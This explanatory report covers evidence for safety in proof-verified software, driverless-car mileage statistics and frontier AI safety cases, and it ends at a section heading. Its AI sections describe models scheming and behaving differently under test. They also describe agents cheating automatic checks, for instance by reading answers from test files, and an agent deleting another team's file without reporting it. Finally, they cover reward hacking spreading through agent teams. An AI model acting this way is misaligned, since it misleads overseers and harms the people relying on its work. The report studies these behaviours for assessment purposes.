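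Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind the proof language Lean, gives a closer comparison of working time. With Claude's help, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for a programming language in 27 working days. He estimated that the job would have taken him five to six months alone, which would make the work with Claude about four or five times faster. He still had to supply the new ideas for the hardest parts.

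More ambitious proofs are appearing too. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several important security properties. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the processor's behaviour, and the computer can't check whether those lines are correct.

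At Sizewell B, the demonstration took one person-year for every 400 lines of code. At that rate, 26,000 lines would take 65 person-years. The comparison is crude, because the Sizewell B figure covered far more than reading code, but it shows how much time the remaining human work could take. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this, but the Signal figures support their argument.

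### Should cheaper evidence raise the threshold?

Under ALARP, or the proposed companion rule ACARP, operators should have to provide more evidence as its cost falls. A proof that would have taken 20 person-years might be grossly disproportionate for a small protection system, but an operator would find it hard to refuse one that takes a few weeks. Littlewood and colleagues' account of cheap measures suggests that many operators would provide such a proof without being required to.

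Cheaper evidence does not by itself justify a higher minimum level of confidence. That level should depend on how much harm a wrong decision could cause and how bad the system could be, and neither changes when proofs become cheaper. If 99% confidence was enough for a plant when proofs were expensive, it is still enough when they are cheap. If it was too low and regulators accepted it only because nobody could afford better, they should raise it. Regulators should still expect operators to exceed the minimum wherever more evidence is cheap.

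The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. Computers can produce thousands of proofs that a program never crashes far more easily than people can find out whether its specification covers every dangerous condition in the reactor. A regulator that only asked for more evidence could get a much longer safety case that leaves the same important doubt about the specification. It would do better to ask operators to spend the savings from automated proof on specifications and test equipment.

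There may also be much more software to assess. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected formal verification to become common as proofs became cheaper, partly because people would want proofs of AI-generated code instead of reviewing it themselves. Total spending on evidence could therefore rise even as each proof becomes cheaper.

Older systems need separate treatment. Like the rewriting rule in Ladkin's sensor example, a rule requiring a formal proof for every system could force a company to replace software that has a good and relevant operating record. The replacement could be less certain to work, even if it were easier to prove correct.

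## What can be demonstrated about self-driving cars?

Of all AI systems, self-driving cars most resemble the systems that safety engineers are used to assessing. Driving is a bounded task, police and insurers already record the harm it causes, and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. A fleet of cars also produces evidence much faster than a reactor protection system does. But deaths are so rare per mile that the death rate is still hard to measure.

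### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a test and applied the usual formula for failure-free testing:

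n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of this estimate, Google's test fleet, which later became the company Waymo, had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles.

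Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving. If they caused 20% fewer deaths, they would need to drive more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. In a much shorter test, the difference could easily be due to chance. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

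A large improvement is easier to demonstrate, but a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would still have only a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A test that allowed up to two deaths would have to cover about 580 million miles, but the same fleet would have an 87% chance of passing.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the reported human injury rate.

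### What the mileage now supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they have had on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals, calculated from those counts, treat the human estimate as exact.

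| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in these places. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports this conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, which gives an interval of roughly 59–75%. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data,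 Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. It is unlikely that all three of its crashes in the most serious category were fatal, but the published totals don't rule this out, and it would put Waymo at about the national average.

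Because so few deaths are expected, one ambiguous case matters a great deal. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so a death like this would probably count if it happened in one of the five areas.

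### How fair is the comparison?

The figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo raises the figure for injury crashes because NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of these crashes are missing from police records. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%.

The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, but a rough limit is possible. Kalra and Paddock cited 41%, 10% and 2.5% as the shares of fatal crashes that involved alcohol, distraction and fatigue. If the same shares applied to injury crashes, and all of those crashes were removed from the human total, Waymo would still have about 60% fewer injury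 crashes.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and the gap was only slightly smaller, at 90%, when it was compared with drivers of the latest cars.

Another problem is that self-driving cars are often empty, so a crash may have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found no passengers in about half of driverless crashes. Crashes of human-driven cars were more likely to injure someone, but empty cars explained about 42% of that difference. Airbags provide a useful check because they deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

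The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule applies to human drivers. But the comparison can't show whether self-driving cars provoke such crashes more often than human drivers do.

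### Changes in software, cities and weather

RAND's calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025).

Waymo has changed its software repeatedly, and its totals combine data from all the versions. Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for each, and that most of the miles are recent. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on safety, but a cautious assessor of the latest version would count only the miles since the last update.

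In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in its four oldest markets. If one version ran for a month, it would have about 10 injury crashes, while human drivers would have about 57 over the same distance, so a month is enough to show an improvement in injuries. Human drivers would have only about three serious-injury crashes, so even a month without any would barely be convincing. A month would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

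Updates can also fail to fix the problem they target. In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall because its cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and said it had already updated the whole fleet. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one violation in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Injury figures leave out such events unless the car hits someone, so a fleet can have an excellent average and still handle one dangerous situation badly.

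Evidence from one city may not apply to another. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and the human rate varies even more. Waymo (2026) says its performance held up as it added airports and new areas, and that after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta it had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These results make success in another similar city more likely. They don't support claims about snow or freeways, because none of these cities gets much snow and the comparison excludes freeways.

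### Simulated miles

Simulation can cover situations too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash in the role of the driver who started it, and 82% in the role of the other driver.

Simulation results depend on how well the simulator predicts how other road users would have reacted. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends establishing confidence in both the simulated behaviour and the software that runs the simulation. Simulating crashes that human drivers caused can show whether the driving software avoids human mistakes, but not whether it makes new ones. For these reasons, simulated miles can't simply be added to miles driven on real roads.

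### Combining mileage with earlier evidence

Simulations, track tests and design reviews can still justify some confidence before a car reaches the road. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with mileage. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Under the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief, 76 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers. An assessor who starts with only 50% confidence would need 300 million miles, slightly more than RAND calculated.

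The result also depends on how much detail the operator records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026) considers a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a self-driving car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and an assessor may know that it failed without knowing in which way.

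If the monitor never fails, ignoring the type of failure makes no difference. In one scenario, it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while an assessor who only counts failures needs a thousandth as many. With weaker beliefs about how often each type of failure occurs, no number of correct decisions can restore confidence once the type is known.

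The difference arises because a pessimistic assessor can suppose that a good monitor almost never makes one particular kind of mistake. A single mistake of that kind is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad, but an assessor who doesn't know the type can't draw this conclusion. A conservative method can therefore give a dangerously optimistic answer when the records are incomplete. The paper's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the records and report the lowest confidence.

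If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, even better records won't always show whether the car would have crashed otherwise, so someone still has to work that out. The paper also doesn't convert the monitor's failures into crashes per mile, so its numbers are not mileage requirements for a whole car.

Real crash reports have similar gaps. Jang used a language model to analyze the descriptions that companies write for the regulator. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles touched showed that the self-driving vehicle had hit the other one, but the analysis of the descriptions gave the same result in only 7 of them. In at least 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the description didn't mention the airbag.

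### Gradual deployment

Companies usually start with a small fleet and expand it if nothing alarming happens, a practice called confidence bootstrapping. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and his colleagues consider this inevitable because of the doubt about early claims.

A small fleet can rule out the worst possibilities first. Cars a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would have a 95% chance of causing a death within 2.75 million miles. The distance is 27.5 million miles for cars ten times as deadly, and RAND's 275 million for cars as deadly as human drivers. An operator that expands its fleet only after driving each distance without a death has the fewest cars on the road when it knows least about them. Injuries and near misses should reveal most problems sooner.

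A delay in fixing a fault leads to more crashes when the fleet is larger. Suppose a fault causes one crash every 10 million miles and takes a month to fix after the first crash. A fleet that drives 15 million miles a month would have 1.5 more crashes in that time on average, and a fleet five times larger would have 7.5. Such an increase is realistic, since Claims Journal mentions reports in October 2026 that Waymo planned to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars.

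The main objection to gradual deployment is that the public bears the risk of the demonstration. Pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part, and most of them get no rides or profits in return. Waymo cites a RAND study in which releasing self-driving cars early prevented more harm than waiting for better ones. But the study assumed that the early cars were already slightly safer than human drivers, which had yet to be shown when deployment began. Waymo can now use its own record to answer the objection as far as injuries are concerned, but a company launching a new system can't rely on that record.

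Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. A San Francisco supervisor, Jackie Fielder, wants residents to be able to vote on whether the cars may operate, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

The public should at least see the results. American companies must report their self-driving cars' crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company had released its driverless miles. People who share the road with other companies' cars bear the same kind of risk without seeing the evidence that is supposed to justify it.

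## What counts as demonstrated safety for a general-purpose AI model?

A self-driving car has one task, driving, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may write software, answer medical questions or work on a company's computers for hours, and its developer can't list everything people will ask it to do. The developer can run many tests by running many copies of the model at once, but several other conditions for meaningful test results are hard to meet.

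### Which conditions of classical testing still hold?

Engineers testing a reactor protection system know what counts as a failure, because the system either shuts down the reactor when it should or doesn't. Failures of AI models are often less clearly defined. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. An outside review led by Stephen Barrett, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), found that the case never defined severe harm. The reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

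They also couldn't tell whether the "model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. More careful writing would fix these problems, but it is harder to define failure where there is no agreed right answer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that in such cases developers often compare an AI system with people or older systems that nobody ever certified.

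The operational profile, the mix of situations in real use, is largely unknown before release and changes afterwards. This matters because a model's reliability depends on that mix, including how often users send it images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in groups of four similar ones, asking each question several times. The nine best models answered every question in a group correctly every time for 83–97% of the text-only groups, but for only 64–89% of the groups with images.

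The version being tested also changes quickly. Sixteen of those 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026. They had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was sending its users' requests to a successor. Lee and colleagues warn that a business may build a product on another company's model and have no control over its updates. Results also depend on a model's settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 45% of the groups entirely right when it reasoned at length before answering and 8% when it didn't. A developer could keep a tested version and its settings fixed, but users would then have to wait for improvements.

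The oracle, which judges whether each result is correct, can be fooled. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's files. These false passes make a model look more capable than it is. That error is on the cautious side when a developer is arguing that the model can't do something dangerous, but it is serious when the claim is that the model does its job well.

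Testers often use another AI model to look for cheating, and that model can miss cases. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute therefore treats its counts of cheating as lower limits. The American standards agency NIST describes its own counts as detections by its current tool, not as facts about any model.

Kelly and colleagues used one model to grade the answers and a second to review those marked wrong. The second model classified only 3% of these as possibly acceptable. But accepting a bad answer is the more dangerous mistake in a safety demonstration, and the check could not detect it because the second model did not review answers marked right.

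Finally, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem, just as running more tests on a simulator that leaves out some real demands does not show how a protection system would handle those demands.

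### Arguing that a model can't do harm

Some developers argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, rather than predicting how it will behave. This is called an inability argument. If a model can't help anyone carry out a cyberattack, it matters much less who uses it or what they ask for. For models that do have the ability, other safety arguments rely on controls around the model or on reasons to trust it.

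Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence an inability argument could support, using a published template for a safety case about cyber misuse. The template's main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim depends on the model not making attackers more effective at known kinds of attack, even without safeguards, and on it posing no risk of new kinds.

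Developers can't test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on them to notice a new kind after release and take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Here the argument shifts from what the model can't do to how the company responds to an emergency.

### Combining the doubts

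A safety case like this holds only if all of its supporting claims are true, so each claim adds some doubt. Barrett and colleagues combined the doubts in two ways, both from the Assurance 2.0 framework. If the claims are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidence in each:

confidence in the whole = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The assessor can also add up the doubts, which gives a floor:

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ), where each doubt d is 1 − c

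Suppose a case has ten claims and the assessor is 95% confident in each. Multiplying the ten confidences gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60% confidence in the whole case. Adding the doubts gives a floor of 1 − 10 × 0.05, or 50%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole case, the ten doubts together can't exceed 5%, so the assessor needs 99.5% confidence in each claim.

| Claims | Confidence in each | Whole case, by multiplying | Whole case, by adding doubts |
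|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 70% | at least 65% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | at least 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | at least 90% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95% | at least 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | no useful floor |

Adding the doubts gives a floor on confidence that holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues wrote that this method also assumes independence. Confidence falls to the floor only if no two claims could be false together. If the claims are all true or all false together, confidence in the whole is 95%, the same as in each claim. Ten claims at 95% are therefore compatible with overall confidence anywhere from 50% to 95%, and an assessor has to know how the claims are connected to narrow that range.

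The seven-day part of the cyber case had seven components, including the assumptions that linked evidence to claims. For 95% confidence in this part alone, Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They thought this would be extremely difficult because the judgements concern future events and poorly understood systems. They also tried lower figures, invented for illustration, such as a 60% chance of detecting every new attack within a day. Multiplying the confidence in each component then gave 20% overall, while adding up the doubts left no confidence at all.

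Both formulas also usually give a lower confidence when a developer makes the case more thorough by replacing one vague claim with five explicit ones, even though this makes the case easier to check. The developer can sometimes raise the confidence again by adding a separate line of argument for the same claim. The developer can also weaken the main claim, for example by claiming only that the chance of an attack causing more than a stated number of deaths is below a stated percentage.

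Even 95% confidence that a model is incapable of helping to cause a catastrophe may be far too low. By the worst-case reasoning used for reactors and airliners, the remaining 5% doubt leaves up to a 5% chance of a catastrophe. A backup claim with separate evidence would help here too. If the developer could show a 99% chance that safeguards would prevent the catastrophe even if the model were capable of helping to cause it, the limit would fall to 0.05%.

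All these calculations need probabilities as inputs. Barrett and colleagues proposed asking language models to play a panel of experts, so that other people could repeat the procedure. That would make the figures less dependent on which experts took part, but they could still be wrong.

### What proxy tests confirm

Testers can't ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one. They then have to infer the model's ability on such tasks from a few test results, and infer from that ability what the model could do in the real world.

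DeepMind's safety case depended on both steps. DeepMind argued that scheming could cause severe harm only if the model had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Proxy tests then provided the evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the stronger claims that it lacked the abilities in the form that would matter in use.

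The same test results can support one claim much better than the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model that can do such tasks fails them 10% of the time. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that a model can't do these tasks becomes 90% confident after it fails. But suppose a model that could be dangerous in real use, with better tools and more information, would still fail these tests 60% of the time. The same failure then raises the assessor's confidence that the model isn't dangerous from 50% to only 61%. The reviewers gave no such figures because they considered the probabilities too subjective.

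*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests measuring how similar proxy tasks are to the tasks of concern. Researchers would first have to show that results on one task predict results on others of a given similarity. The example threshold is an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in the other results. This would be better than assuming that a proxy works, but it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot for a claim about severe harm.

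The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Nobody had hidden anything, but the update went out through a trusted channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it. The reviewers' other main example, a faulty program that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below their own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike case shows that one accepted change can cause severe harm, but not how much stealth a model would need to make such a change deliberately.

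An inability claim can also stop being true. Developers are working to improve some of the abilities that would undermine DeepMind's case, because those abilities make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what new behaviour would invalidate it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have lacked the abilities in question, and none of this shows that it was dangerous. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests. They didn't know whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or written it as research, but they judged it by the standard for a decision. They concluded that tests of a model's behaviour can't provide enough assurance on their own when severe harm is possible.

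### Average performance and dependable performance

Most people who use a model want it to do something well, and showing that it does requires a different kind of evidence. Benchmarks usually report how often a model succeeds on one try. A business that runs the same task thousands of times also needs to know whether the model will succeed every time.

Kelly and colleagues measured both with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often a model would get a whole group right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times.

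The five most consistent models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the groups on average. The table shows their results and those of two Anthropic models. The last column uses the single-try figure to calculate the share of groups that would have all 16 answers right if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
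|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did better than independence would predict because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Inconsistent answers are harder for an assessor to deal with, because a model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has an 83% chance of passing a single test on it and can then fail on the same question in use.

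A model's success on some questions was also a poor predictor of its success on similar ones. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four similar questions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and an assessor who had tested only the other three would have had little warning of this failure.

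Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. They also do not show that people are more dependable, because the people who tried the original questions in the final set were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models.

Even a perfect score would demonstrate little by the standards of safety engineering. If a model answered 544 independent questions without a mistake, the formula for failure-free testing would give 99% confidence only that its error rate on such questions was below about 0.8%. Asking each question six times adds less evidence than it seems to, because a model's answers to the same question tend to agree.

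### What a cheating rate can demonstrate

A model can behave consistently and still do the wrong thing. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, may pass an automatic check without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat in this way. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which an agent cheated was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

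*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Faisal gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests provide strong evidence that some models cheat much more than others under these conditions, and they disprove any claim that the worst models rarely cheat. Small differences between models are weaker evidence, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

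A low cheating rate is weak evidence that a model is safe to rely on. Gray Swan repeats each version of a scenario five times. Suppose an agent completed 125 runs, five in each of 25 scenarios, and never cheated. If the runs were independent, we could be 99% confident only that it cheats in fewer than about 3.6% of such runs. If all five runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, they would amount to only 25 independent tests, and the limit would be about 17%.

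The average also gives each scenario equal weight, however common it is in real work. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company that used the model mainly for that kind of work would see it cheat in about one run in five.

Other agents can change the rate too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if it had been accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop others from cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The failure rate in a team can therefore be much higher than the rate measured on single agents, and the failures will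 come in clusters.

How often a model cheats doesn't show how much harm its cheating could do. AISI has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An agent that cheats on one task in a hundred is much more dangerous if it can change the software that runs a power station than if it only edits documents.

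Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers can't train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario resembles their own work. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Should AI safety cases follow established practice?

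In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Researchers often justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to the method's record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI developers don't adopt the practices behind that record.

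In those industries, engineers begin by identifying hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable. They then change the design to control the risks, and keep the safety case up to date until the system is retired. AI safety cases have mostly addressed whether to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and for which tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the safety argument. An AI developer could similarly change what a model learns in training to limit its knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. The reviewers of DeepMind's case also wanted a hazard analysis and evidence about the company's own processes.

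Lee and colleagues reply that the traditional approach assumes that people understand the system. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification, know what its parts do and can work out how they might fail. AI developers train a model on huge amounts of data and discover afterwards what it can do. A safety case completed at the design stage would miss unexpected abilities. They want developers to revise the case as tests reveal new abilities, and to link its claims to continuing measurements.

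Like Feakins and colleagues, Lee and colleagues build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence, and both groups want the cases to change throughout a system's life. They differ mainly over what evidence from development can show. Careful development is a good way to make a model safer. But Littlewood found too little data to infer a reliability figure from the quality of the development process, even for ordinary software, and developers have less experience of how a training decision affects a new model. For now, the recommendations of Feakins and colleagues are more convincing as a way to achieve safety than as a way to demonstrate it.

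Lee and colleagues make the older industries sound more certain than they were. At Sizewell B, nobody could be sure that the software was free of dangerous faults, and the safety case relied partly on the hard-wired backup. AI developers could similarly limit what a model can access and put simple controls outside it, without having to understand the model completely. This approach is easier for a model with one job than for one that millions of people use for different purposes, because the controls have to allow all the legitimate uses.

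Established practice also requires independent people to check the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most important claims about frontier models are often the hardest to reproduce, because developers withhold the test questions or methods. Publishing this material can be dangerous, so they propose confidential review for sensitive evidence. If trusted reviewers can't see the evidence either, researchers could report the claim but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. The proposal covers only papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, but it follows the same principle as Britain's nuclear regulator, which gives little credit to a system that its operator can't explain.

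Companies that build products on frontier models have a similar problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company would need a safety case for the model as one component of its system, but frontier developers don't currently supply safety cases for their models.

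They also warn that a coherent safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because AI can now write much of the document. They would ask the person who approves a system to explain the safety argument, challenge its weak points, and predict what would happen if conditions changed. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

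## Who decides whether an AI model has been shown to be safe enough?

The person who approves a frontier model for release usually works for the company that built it. That company also chooses the safety tests, pays for most of them and decides what result is good enough. In 2026 the US government also began to restrict some releases, at first without any published standard of evidence.

### How companies set their own thresholds

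After the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. A typical framework sets thresholds for the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and for how well the company's safeguards must work once a model has those abilities. If the safeguards fall short, the company should stop developing or releasing the model until they improve.

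For this to demonstrate safety, the company also needs a limit on acceptable risk and a reason to believe that the safeguards keep the risk below it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, looked for these elements in all twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

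| What a demonstration needs | What the twelve frameworks contained |
|---|---|
| A limit on risk, stated as a probability and a severity | None had one |
| A measurable target for safeguards against misuse | None had one |
| Reasons, given in advance, why meeting the thresholds keeps risk within the limit | None gave them |
| A role for internal auditors | Seven scored zero |

A measurable target could be that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeed. OpenAI came closer than most to defining the harm it wanted to prevent, which included the death or grave injury of thousands of people, but it didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that figure, nobody can work out how much doubt about the safeguards is tolerable, and therefore how much evidence is enough.

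The frameworks' wording also leaves companies a lot of freedom. Under many of them, the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, so one company's lower standards could justify another's.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for commitments to outside audits but could not check whether the auditors were any good. They also acknowledged that scoring involves judgement, and that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The missing safeguard targets are better evidence than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a document states a numerical target.

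### The Claude Opus 4 decision

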